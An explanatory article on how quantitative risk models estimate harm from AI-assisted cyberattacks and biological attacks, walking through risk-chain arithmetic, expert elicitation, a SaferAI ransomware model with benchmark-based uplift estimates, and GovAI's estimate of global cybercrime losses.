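# How risk models of AI misuse differ between cyberattacks and biological attacks

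## How a risk chain turns attacks into expected harm

Risk models of AI misuse estimate how much harm people could do with the help of AI systems. Researchers have built them in particular for cyberattacks, in which someone breaks into computer systems, disrupts them or uses them to extort money, and for biological attacks, in which someone deliberately spreads a disease or toxin. Cyberattacks happen every day and are recorded in police complaints, insurance claims and incident reports. Biological attacks are rare and have mostly failed, but a severe one could kill millions of people.

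AI companies mostly decide which safeguards a system needs by testing what it can do. A risk model also estimates the resulting damage, which depends as well on who the attackers are, how often they try and what they hit. The arithmetic is much the same for a stolen database and an epidemic, but the two differ in how anyone could find out the numbers that go into it.

### The four factors

A risk chain is a model that estimates harm by multiplying factors that run from would-be attackers to damage. In its general form it has four:

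attackers × attempts per attacker per year × success probability × harm per success = expected harm per year

Suppose that 1,000 criminals each attempt 100 attacks a year, that one attempt in ten succeeds, and that each success costs the victim $10,000. The attempt rate, or the number of attacks tried per year, is 100,000. About 10,000 of them succeed, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. Expected harm is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and the actual harm in any particular year may be very different.

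*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses these four factors in a method developed at SaferAI, a research organisation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines attackers and attempts into a single volume, which gives N × P × h. Other modellers divide the factors further, and a model of an epidemic started by one attacker may have six. Counting attackers and attempts separately is useful for AI, because a chatbot that teaches beginners adds attackers, while a tool that automates tedious work lets existing attackers try more often.

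Multiplying averages gives the correct expected harm only if the factors are uncorrelated. If the attackers who succeed most often also do the most damage per successful attack, the product is too low. Modelers usually correct for this by running a separate chain for each type of attack and adding the results.

The chain represents the effect of AI as changes to its factors. The baseline is the value of a factor, or of the whole chain, when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. Uplift is the change caused by their use of AI. Suppose AI raises the criminals' attempts from 100,000 to 150,000 a year and their success probability from 10% to 12%, but does not change the harm per success. Successes then rise to 18,000 a year and expected harm to $180 million, because the uplifts of 50% and 20% compound to 80%. Anterola and colleagues define the harm that AI adds as expected harm with AI minus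 expected harm without it, which is $80 million here.

That subtraction makes the estimate of AI's effect depend on the baseline. The same 80% increase on a baseline of $1 billion would add $800 million, so any error in the baseline carries over into the estimate. The baseline is also gradually becoming hypothetical, because AI is already in use and modellers must reconstruct from older records what criminals would have done without it.

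### Why the steps of an attack multiply

Most attacks succeed only if several steps succeed. An extortionist might have to get into a company's network, spread through it and then persuade the company to pay. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 40% and 50%, the attack's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. This calculation uses the rule, given in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025), that the probability of A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Each number is a conditional probability, so the 40% is the chance of spreading for an attacker who has already got in, and the final 50% is the chance of payment once the attacker has done both.

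Ignoring that each step's probability depends on passing the earlier ones can cause large errors. Imagine a three-step attack in which half of all attackers are skilled and pass any step 90% of the time, while the other half pass 10% of the time. If everyone tried every step, half would pass each one, so a modeller who ignored the conditions would multiply 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 and get 12.5%. The true figure is 36.5%, because those who pass the first step are mostly skilled, which raises the pass rate to 82% at the second step and 89% at the third. With five steps, the same mistake gives an answer that is too low by a factor of more than nine. Multiplying many plausible probabilities easily produces a small number, so readers should check whether the later probabilities describe all attackers or only those who reach that step.

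A chain can also contain alternative steps, only one of which has to succeed. Anterola and colleagues give the example of an intruder who can enter either by phishing (tricking someone into handing over access) or by exploiting a software flaw. The attacker fails only if both methods fail. If one method has a 30% chance of success, the other has a 20% chance, and the two are independent, the chance of entry is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

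Because the model multiplies the success rates of the steps, the most AI can contribute at any one step depends on how often attackers already pass it. If the other steps stay the same, AI help that raises a step's success rate from 90% to 100% makes the whole attack about a ninth more likely to succeed, while help that raises it from 1% to 100% makes the attack a hundred times as likely to succeed.

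### Where the numbers come from

A factor's value can be a measured frequency, an inference from data, or an expert's judgement. A measured frequency is a count of what happened, such as the successes among 100,000 logged attempts. An inference also depends on stated assumptions. For example, a researcher might measure how often volunteers complete a task in a laboratory and assume that real attackers would do about as well. Paté-Cornell's list is longer, running from direct statistics through data on similar systems, test results and models to expert opinion, but the middle items all count as inferences here because they need some assumption to apply to the case at hand.

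Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, analysed a commercial database of 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. The number of events in the database is a count, but the cost of a typical cyberattack has to be inferred. The researchers think it safe to assume that many events are missing from the database because companies are reluctant to report them, and only 4,667 entries, 3.5% of the total, carry a loss above zero. Using the average of those losses as the cost of a typical cyberattack assumes that the missing losses are similar to the recorded ones.

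In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) drew a related distinction between frequency, which is the result of repeated trials and in principle measurable, and probability, which is a measure of someone's state of knowledge. On this view, probabilities are meant for situations where data is scarce, so scarcity is no objection to using them. This is a fair point, but it doesn't make the resulting number accurate.

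Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect such numbers. In a Delphi study, experts make estimates, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. They usually give a range as well as a best guess. A 90% interval is a range that the expert gives a 90% chance of containing the true value, so about nine out of ten such intervals from an expert with good judgement should contain it.

Researchers can check this when the true values later become known. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on and around the Great Barrier Reef, including starfish density and water temperature. The groups' 80% intervals contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterward, close to the ideal 80%. Neither years of experience nor participants' ratings of their own expertise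 predicted accuracy.

Other studies give less reason to trust expert estimates. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) surveyed 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians and other specialists in April 2020. The median expert expected 30,000 deaths in the UK by the end of the year; the official count was 75,346. Across the four questions asked, the share of experts whose 75% interval contained the outcome ranged from 36% to 57%. This was a quick survey with no discussion round, so a careful elicitation might have done better. But *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) examined 49 formal elicitations in which experts also answered test questions with known answers, and only 133 of the 516 experts passed a basic test of statistical accuracy. Most of the panels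 included at least one expert who passed, which is the argument for testing experts and giving more weight to those who do well.

Nobody can run that test on the question that matters for an attack that has never happened. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) distinguishes topics where some people know enough to support a prediction from topics where nobody does. The difficulty of a laboratory technique is probably a topic of the first kind, while the number of people who will want to cause an epidemic next year may well be one of the second.

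Once each factor has a range, a modeller combines the ranges, usually by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the product is. In the example of the criminals' $100 million, suppose the attempt rate, the success probability and the harm per success each have a 90% interval from a third of the central value to three times it. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for expected harm runs from about $15 million to $670 million. The average of the draws is about $195 million, almost twice the figure from multiplying the central values, because the high draws lie much further from the centre than the low ones. More draws make the distribution smoother but add no information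 about the factors, so if the experts' ranges were too narrow, the interval for expected harm will be too narrow as well.

### Two chains with the same expected harm

The criminals' chain has frequent attempts and small losses. For comparison, a hypothetical chain has one attempt per century, a 1% chance of success and $1 trillion of damage if the attack succeeds.

| | Frequent chain | Rare chain |
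|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 a year | 1 per century |
| Success probability | 10% | 1% |
| Harm per success | $10,000 | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm | $100 million a year | $100 million a year |
| Average number of successes in ten years | 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Chance of ten years without a success | effectively zero | 99.9% |

The frequent chain produces about 10,000 successes every year, give or take 1%. The rare chain produces one success every 10,000 years on average. An insurer could cover the frequent chain by collecting a little over $100 million a year in premiums, but a single success of the rare chain would bankrupt it. Kaplan and Garrick called the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a common nuisance. They proposed describing a risk by its whole curve, which shows how likely a loss of each size is. Paté-Cornell likewise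 calls expected value an insufficient definition of risk, because many decision makers reasonably care more about the extremes than about the average.

The two chains differ just as much in what an observer can learn from them. Someone who logs every attempt in the frequent chain for ten years will have recorded a million attempts and about 100,000 successes, enough to estimate the success probability to within a small fraction of a percentage point. If AI raised that probability from 10% to 11%, there would be 1,000 extra successes a year, compared with a normal fluctuation of about 95, and a good statistician would probably notice within a couple of months.

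Ten years of records cannot give the right average loss for the rare chain. There is a 90% chance that nobody attempted an attack in that time, and the recorded average is most likely zero. In the one case in a thousand where an attack has succeeded, the average is $100 billion a year, which is a thousand times too high. A decade without a successful attack also rules out little. Even if successes came at a rate of 0.3 a year, which would mean $300 billion of expected harm annually, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in ten years. If AI multiplied the success probability by ten, the chance of a decade without a success would fall only from 99.9% to 99%.

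So the values in the chain for rare attacks have to come from inference or judgement. Dividing an attack into steps is the only real help, because researchers may be able to test some steps separately even if the whole attack has never succeeded.

Real harms vary in size, and the rare chain is a crude picture of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, extreme events make up much of the total harm. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than about 1,000 people. The median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. In their fitted curve for the larger epidemics, a death toll ten times as large is only about a quarter as likely. The biggest events therefore dominate the average, and a sample without one will understate it. Correcting for this, Cirillo and Taleb put the mean at 7 million.

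That correction depends on the shape of the curve. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the data and found that distributions with less heavy tails could fit them equally well. Seventy-two epidemics are too few to settle which shape is right. None of them was an attack, so a modeller who uses them to estimate the harm from a deliberate release is also assuming that the two are comparable.

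Cyber losses also have heavy tails, but the frequent chain leaves this out by assuming that every victim loses $10,000. In the database that Shevchenko and colleagues used, the 858 malicious data breaches with a recorded loss have a median loss of $0.5 million and a mean of $22 million. If losses in the frequent chain were that uneven, its yearly total would vary by about 8% instead of 1%, and by more if the worst breach has yet to happen.

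## A ransomware model for small firms

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates the yearly worldwide losses from each. SaferAI published one of the nine chains in enough detail to trace each number to its source. The attackers range from an amateur who redirects a firm's invoice payments to a state's best hackers stealing weapon designs. In between are tiny groups that steal data or sell access to other criminals, gangs that take websites offline or extort companies, and state hackers who sabotage electricity suppliers. Ransomware and sabotage each have two models, one for smaller targets and one for larger targets, to see whether AI helps attackers of smaller targets attack larger ones.

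Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. The attackers in this model are groups of about ten people with roughly $1 million. They are affiliates of a larger criminal operator, which supplies the ransomware and takes about 20% of each ransom. They get in through an unpatched flaw in an internet-facing system, then encrypt the victim's data and also steal it so that they can threaten to publish it, a tactic known as double extortion. The victims have 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

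### Ten attacking groups

Nobody has counted the groups that fit this description. Murray and colleagues start with an estimate of all affiliates and cut it down.

| Step | Value | Running result | Data or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of the three largest operators | 3 × 150 | 450 | Assumption, guided by a count of 193 at one operator, LockBit |
| Affiliates of five other operators | 5 × 50 | 700 in total | Assumption |
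| Share that are groups of about ten people | one third | about 200 | Assumption |
| Share that attack firms of this size | 40% | 80 | Assumption, close to a reported 39% of victims |
| Share that use double extortion | 40% | 32 | Data, picked from conflicting figures |
| Share that get in through a software flaw | 29% | about 10 | Data from a survey of victims |

The calculation uses an actual count of attackers only for LockBit. It covers eight operators, although the researchers estimated from industry reports that about 80 were active. If the other 72 had just ten affiliates each, the total of 700 would double. The share for double extortion is also uncertain. Other reports that the researchers list found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Data theft isn't always double extortion, since some criminals steal data without encrypting anything, but a share of 80% would also double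 the final count.

The last row has a different problem, because the model uses 29% as a share of groups when it is a share of incidents. A group may well use a software flaw one week and a stolen password the next. The "most likely" figure of 10 is therefore best read as the activity of ten groups that carry out only this kind of attack.

The 90% interval runs from 1 to 40 groups. For the low end, the researchers assume that 10% of affiliates are ten-person groups, that 25% of those attack firms of this size and that 20% of those use double extortion. For the high end, they use 50%, 50% and 70%. Both ends assume a total of 700 affiliates, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about that total, which has the weakest support of all the numbers.

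### Two hundred attempts per group

An attempt begins when a group tries to exploit a flaw in a particular company's system. Scanning the internet for such flaws doesn't count. The number of attempts depends heavily on this definition. One published figure of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022 would mean about 500 a day for every person working as an affiliate.

Since no usable count of attempts exists, Murray and colleagues made three rough estimates. One is based on the labour each attempt takes, and all its inputs are assumptions. Half of all attempts are assumed to fail after one person-day, a quarter to fail after five, and a quarter to take ten and perhaps succeed. That averages 4.25 person-days, which they round to five. Six members working full time could then make six attempts a week, but the researchers thought this too much for a small group and halved it, which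 gives about 150 a year.

Another estimate, 350 attempts a year per group, is based on records of past attacks. LockBit had more than 2,500 victims over four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. Two affiliates convicted in the United States each had at least 12 victims over two or three years. The researchers take three or four successes per person per year, assume that one attempt in ten succeeds, and multiply by the ten people in a group. Multiplying by ten suits the convicted affiliates, who were individuals, but may not suit the LockBit figure, which is per affiliate, because the earlier calculation treats an affiliate as a whole group. If a group of ten has only three or four successes a year, it makes about 35 attempts, a tenth of the estimate.

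The highest figure, 400, is the number of attempts a group would need to collect one ransom a month, which the researchers think would keep its members motivated. This assumes that 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of those victims pay.

The final estimate is 200 attempts a year, with a 90% interval from 75 to 500, and it gives most weight to the labour estimate. The two higher estimates use the success probability from the next step in the chain. If that probability is too low, these estimates are too high, and the two errors partly cancel when the factors are multiplied.

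### Nine steps to a successful attack

MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, divides cyberattacks into 14 kinds of step. Murray and colleagues drop three because a quick attack can skip them or another step already covers them. They set the probability of two more, finding a target and preparing tools, to 100% because an attempt in this model starts only after both are done. Each of the remaining nine steps has a conditional probability.

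| Step | Best estimate | 90% interval | Chance of completing all steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit the flaw and get in | 60% | 25–90% | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | 30% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 21% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% | 17.9% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 11.6% |
| Gather data worth stealing | 90% | 75–95% | 10.4% |
| Keep remote control | 90% | 80–100% | 9.4% |
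| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% | 8.0% |
| Encrypt files and block recovery | 80% | 60–90% | 6.4% |

No single step looks very hard, yet only about one attempt in 16 succeeds. Even perfect AI help at every step would therefore make an attack at most about 16 times as likely to succeed, but the number of attackers has no such limit.

All nine probabilities are judgements. The researchers looked for success rates of exploits and found none, partly because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims do not report every attack. They did find facts about defences. For gaining administrator rights, they cite a report that only 34% of medium-sized companies require a second proof of identity at login. For spreading through the network, they cite a security company whose detector for that step spotted 44% of ransomware attacks, and a British survey in which 34% of firms kept a backup physically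 cut off from the internet. For the final step, they cite a claim that 58% of backups fail during recovery. These facts make some values more plausible than others, but turning them into a probability still takes judgement.

A cybersecurity expert reviewed the baseline. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe a test of whether such reviews work. They gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three, so this expert was reading critically. The test shows that the other nine looked reasonable to someone who knows the field, but not that they were right. Other researchers have since reused the ransomware model's step probabilities, so the weak basis for those probabilities matters beyond this one estimate.

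### Damage and the total

A successful attack costs the victim $815,000 on average in this model, including $650,000 for recovery. The recovery estimate is close to the $638,000 average that a survey by the security company Sophos found among firms with 100 to 250 employees. However, Sophos asked companies about their most serious attack, so its average may be too high for a typical one.

The other $165,000 is the ransom, averaged over victims who pay and victims who don't. Chainalysis and Coveware, two companies that track ransom payments, estimate that about 30% of victims pay. Sophos reports an average payment of $106,000 for firms with this revenue. Murray and colleagues treat that figure as a median. To estimate the mean, they multiply it by about five, the ratio of the mean ransom demand to the median demand in an earlier Sophos survey, and get $550,000. If the $106,000 was a mean,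 the expected ransom would be $32,000. The total damage would fall by only about a sixth, because most of it is recovery cost.

The whole baseline is therefore:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $815,000 = about $104 million a year

The researchers round the damage to $0.8 million and report $102 million. Either way, the model has about 128 successful attacks a year.

The model implies that each group would collect $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. The researchers find this plausible but on the low side, since one convicted LockBit affiliate extorted $1.9 million over three years, about three times as much per year. If each of the roughly 3,000 affiliates they think are active collected $210,000, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million Chainalysis recorded worldwide in 2024.

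The comparison with the worldwide total supports the estimate of what one member earns, but not the assumption that there are ten groups. If the model had 20 groups, both the ransom income and the number of people earning it would double, and the worldwide total would still come out at $600 million.

### From test scores to uplift

Nobody has measured how much AI changes these factors for real ransomware groups, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to infer the changes from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI companies' risk thresholds rely on benchmarks alone or on narrow scenarios. Both teams instead propose a Bayesian network, a model that shows which quantities each probability depends on. In the ransomware model, every factor that the experts estimated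 depends on a benchmark score.

The SaferAI team looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of hacking exercises, ranked in difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them. The researchers tied five factors to BountyBench: getting in, running code, gaining administrator rights, the number of groups and the number of attempts. They tied another five to Cybench: spreading through the network, encrypting files, getting the victim to pay, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery.

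Some of these links are weak. Cybench is linked to ransom negotiations only because it includes cryptography tasks, and better encryption might put more pressure on the victim. The researchers doubt that either benchmark has much to do with the size of a ransom. They also left out the four steps with a baseline of 85% or more, to reduce the experts' workload. Each of those steps has little room to improve, but raising all four to 100% would make attacks 71% more likely to succeed.

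For each factor, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assumed that an AI system could reliably solve it and all easier ones but would usually fail at harder ones. They then estimated the factor for attackers with unrestricted access to that system.

Real AI systems don't always solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to the researchers came from an OpenAI agent that found five of the flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their difficulty ranking. To place the agent on the scale, they added up these positions to get 113, then counted how many positions, starting from 1, they could add together without exceeding that total. The first 14 positions add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113. The model therefore treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved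 only two of those 14 and three harder ones.

The scores date from October 2025. Performance on Cybench had risen from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model's "state of the art" went out of date quickly. The researchers also modelled AI that can solve the hardest chosen task on each benchmark, which they call saturation. Under their methodology paper, a benchmark qualifies only if the best systems still score well below the maximum, because a benchmark that every leading system passes can't measure further progress. Once every leading system passes the fixed pair of benchmarks in a chain, the chain needs new benchmarks and a new round of expert estimates.

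### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a two-round Delphi study. It followed a protocol that Hemming and colleagues had tested with measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. In each round, every expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of five tasks under each of ten factors. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range.

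The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the probabilities of the steps. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how far estimates can differ. But the disagreement over quantities also grew as the AI became more capable, while the disagreement over probabilities stayed about the same.

Their reasons show why the number of attackers is so hard to estimate. Some experts thought AI would bring in new groups, which could use old ransomware code without an operator. Others replied that technical skill isn't the main barrier to becoming an affiliate. LockBit, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if they know the name behind it. The experts recognized that AI could take over slow technical work such as finding flaws, but some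 doubted that groups would want to attempt many more attacks and draw attention to themselves. The numbers of attackers and attempts depend on criminals' motives and business arrangements, and a score on a hacking test is poor evidence for either.

Experts had similar trouble with only one probability, the chance that a victim pays. Several found it hard to say whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating.

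Some of the answers suggest that the task was too demanding for the experts. One apparently overlooked a factor's baseline and gave a value under AI use that was a third of it. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. It measures only whether experts allow for disagreement, and the whole group could still be wrong.

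Because the study took so much expert time, the researchers also tried simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different roles, among them a network defender, a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and had each role estimate the same factors. These are the most likely values from the simulated experts for some of them:

| Factor | Baseline | With AI of October 2025 | With AI at saturation |
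|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Multiplied together, these changes raise expected harm to a little over twice the baseline with the AI of October 2025 and to more than five times the baseline at saturation, although no single value doubles. The uncertainty is much larger than the change. In the Monte Carlo simulation, the 90% interval for yearly losses runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion with the AI of October 2025, and from $30 million to $2.9 billion at saturation.

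The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large. The human experts were, if anything, assessing a weaker version of October 2025 AI, as measured by Cybench. The hardest suitable task on their shorter list had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, compared with 43 minutes for the simulated experts' hardest task. Some agreement on probabilities is to be expected, since both groups saw the same baselines and had limited room to move away from them. Nobody knows which group's estimates are more accurate where they differ.

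In the other eight models, simulated experts supplied all the estimates of uplift, and one human checked them for implausible values. If the simulated experts are too cautious about quantities in general, those models understate the effect of AI.

In seven of the nine models, the AI of October 2025 raises expected harm, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Oddly, it lowers expected harm in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers an average even if the most likely value doesn't change. At least part of the apparent reduction in harm is therefore an artefact of how the language model expressed uncertainty.

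### Asking for the total instead

Critics of this approach object that we learn less from multiplying so many factors than from showing experts an AI system and asking how much damage it will cause. An expert can consider everything at once. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will try them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on security, and the easiest victims may already have been hit. The ransomware model holds defences constant and doesn't link profit to the number of attackers. An expert can also consider much more about an AI system than its scores on two benchmarks.

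Murray and colleagues concede part of this in their methodology paper. They write that people who estimate a broad outcome can draw on knowledge they couldn't spell out, while a detailed model will always miss some of the ways an attack could go. But they argue that narrow questions are easier to answer, because a broad question forces each expert to weigh many considerations at once. Experts are also more likely to imagine different attackers and victims when the question is broad, so their answers may differ for reasons unrelated to AI. A chain with published numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

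The ransomware study supports this to some extent. It traced much of the disagreement to quantities such as the number of attackers, a source that a single question about total damage would not have revealed. A security team could also use the step probabilities to decide which defences to improve, even if the $102 million figure is badly wrong.

But finding a disagreement doesn't settle it, and a chain of factors can hide other disagreements. If experts agree on every factor but expect very different amounts of damage, they must disagree about how the factors combine, and in this model the researchers made that choice for them. The nine experts estimated only the factors. The obvious test would be to ask the same people to estimate the total too, and later compare each answer with recorded losses.

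## Measuring the world's losses from cybercrime

Comparing a risk model with recorded losses is useful only if the records are good. Published estimates of the world's yearly losses from cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, even though cybercrime ought to have some of the best records.

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried to narrow this range in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They wanted a baseline for judging the effect of AI, and estimated the cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If $500 billion is right, a 20% increase caused by AI would add $100 billion a year, an amount that some AI companies have treated as catastrophic in their safety policies.

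### Why earlier estimates differ so much

The GovAI researchers reviewed 27 estimates, 20 of which they calculated themselves from other people's data. The highest came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which published three models in 2018 with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two add up what companies could lose if attackers hit everything they could reach, without accounting for how likely an attack is. The $10.1 trillion model treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third model takes the share of revenue that companies lost in about 900 recorded incidents and applies it to entire industries, as if every firm had suffered one. Its total equals about 22% of world output. In terms of the risk chain, all three models include the harm per successful attack but not a realistic number of successful attacks. RAND's researchers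 weren't trying to measure actual losses, although people often cite their totals as if they were.

Cybersecurity Ventures' *Global Cybercrime Damage Cost Predictions in USD, 2025 to 2031* (2025) puts global cybercrime losses for 2025 at $10.5 trillion, 21 times GovAI's estimate. Growing the company's 2021 figure by 15% a year gives almost exactly the same number, so it looks more like an extrapolation than a measurement. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that security companies' headline figures may be inflated because large numbers bring publicity.

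Their own estimate relies mostly on victim surveys. Unlike a count of complaints, a survey of a random sample also includes people who never told the police.

### From 2,180 British firms to the world

For businesses, the researchers used a 2025 British government survey of 2,180 firms. It covers firms of all sizes and gives average losses in money, which many similar surveys don't.

| Step | Value | Running result | Data or assumption |
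|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | 43% of firms | Survey |
| Share of those that suffered a harmful outcome | 16% | 6.9% of firms | Survey |
| Average cost of the worst incident | £8,260 | $730 per firm | Survey |
| British firms with employees | 1.43 million | $1.0 billion | Official count |
| Cost of all incidents relative to the worst one | × 3 | $3.1 billion | Judgement |
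| Whole economy relative to the private sector | × 1.8 | $5.6 billion | Assumption that losses follow output |
| World relative to Britain | × 32 | about $180 billion | Assumption that losses follow output |

Lukosiute and colleagues round the result to $200 billion. The survey supports only the first billion dollars, which the last three rows multiply by about 170.

The factor of three is the weakest of these. The survey asked firms only for the cost of their most disruptive incident, but firms that noticed any attacks had about 20 a year on average. The world total would be $60 billion if the worst incident were the only costly one, and $1.2 trillion if all 20 were equally costly. The researchers think the true total is closer to the low end, because a few bad incidents usually account for most of the damage.

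Fewer than 80 of the firms that gave cost data had 250 or more employees, so including or missing one very large company could shift the average considerably. The British government itself cautions against extrapolating from these costs. Losses also aren't proportional to economic output everywhere. The security company Kaspersky, for example, finds less ransomware in Russia and nearby countries, probably because many ransomware gangs live there.

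The estimate for individuals uses a survey of about 10,000 American adults that Breen, Herley and Redmiles ran in 2020. It covers six crimes, including card fraud, extortion and paying for goods that never arrive. Multiplying each crime's frequency by its average loss and adding the results gives $49 per adult per year. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of that, but only 1.1% of respondents lost money to it, so most of the figure depends on the answers of roughly 110 people.

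The calculation then allows for crimes that the survey left out. It uses the six crimes' share of individuals' complaints to the FBI, which was about 30% in 2019. After adjusting for inflation and scaling up to all American adults and then to the world, it gives about $200 billion. By 2024, that share had fallen to 14% as other kinds of fraud grew. Using 14% would raise the result to about $445 billion and the total for all cybercrime to about $750 billion.

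The last $100 billion is spending on security. Market research firms estimate that the world spent between $155 billion and $244 billion on it in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion and count half, because some of the money pays for cleaning up after attacks and is already included in the business figure, but they have no data on the right proportion.

The total excludes stolen designs, damaged reputations, most lost sales, harm to national security and the distress of victims. But it includes some costs that a model of cyberattacks would leave out. Much of the $200 billion for individuals comes from fraud in which nobody broke into a computer, although the researchers point out that fraudsters often use stolen data. The total also includes security spending, which firms pay for whether or not an attack succeeds. The $200 billion for businesses is therefore the closest comparison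 for most chains in SaferAI's style.

### Thirty times the losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with total losses of $16.6 billion. GovAI's estimate is thirty times as large.

Part of the gap is geographic, because most complaints come from Americans and world output is 3.8 times that of the United States. Another factor of 1.8 comes from security spending and cleaning up after attacks, which make up about $225 billion of the $500 billion and which the FBI mostly doesn't record. That leaves a factor of about 4.4 for under-reporting, which would mean that victims report 23% of their losses by value.

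This is a plausible share. The centre's head said that only 10% to 12% of American victims complained in 2016, and people with larger losses are probably more likely to complain. But the estimate depends heavily on this share. When Lukosiute and colleagues scaled up the FBI's figure directly, they got $630 billion in stolen or extorted money if victims report 10% of losses, and $70 billion if they report 90%.

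The FBI has since published its figures for 2025. Complaints rose to 1,008,597 (HSToday, *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*). Losses rose by 26% to $20.9 billion, 85% of it from fraud (Help Net Security, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*, 2026). The rise in losses is larger than the 20% that GovAI's researchers worry about, but it could reflect more crime, more complaints per crime or a few very large cases.

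The FBI also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of total losses. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls this figure a floor. Losses from fraud that involved AI are probably higher, since victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI to write a message. But the harm that AI added could be less than $893 million, because some of these victims would have lost their money even if the scammer hadn't used AI.

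### Attacks that nobody counts

All these figures are based on victims. GovAI's method multiplies the number of potential victims by the share who suffer harm and by the average cost, so it doesn't require an attempt rate or a success probability. Losses are better known than either of these because people who lose $5,000 usually notice and can tell the FBI or an interviewer, while a company whose filter deletes a malicious email may never learn that it was attacked.

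Estimates of success rates therefore depend on the source of the data. About 256,000 of the complaints the FBI received in 2024, or 30%, involved a loss. In the British survey, firms that noticed attacks had about 20 each, and 16% of these firms suffered harm. If each harmed firm was harmed once, about 0.8% of noticed attacks succeeded. The FBI figure is far too high as a success probability because people who lost nothing have little reason to complain. The British figure leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. The ransomware model's estimate of 6.4% falls between the two, but this only weakly supports it because the model uses its own definition of an attempt.

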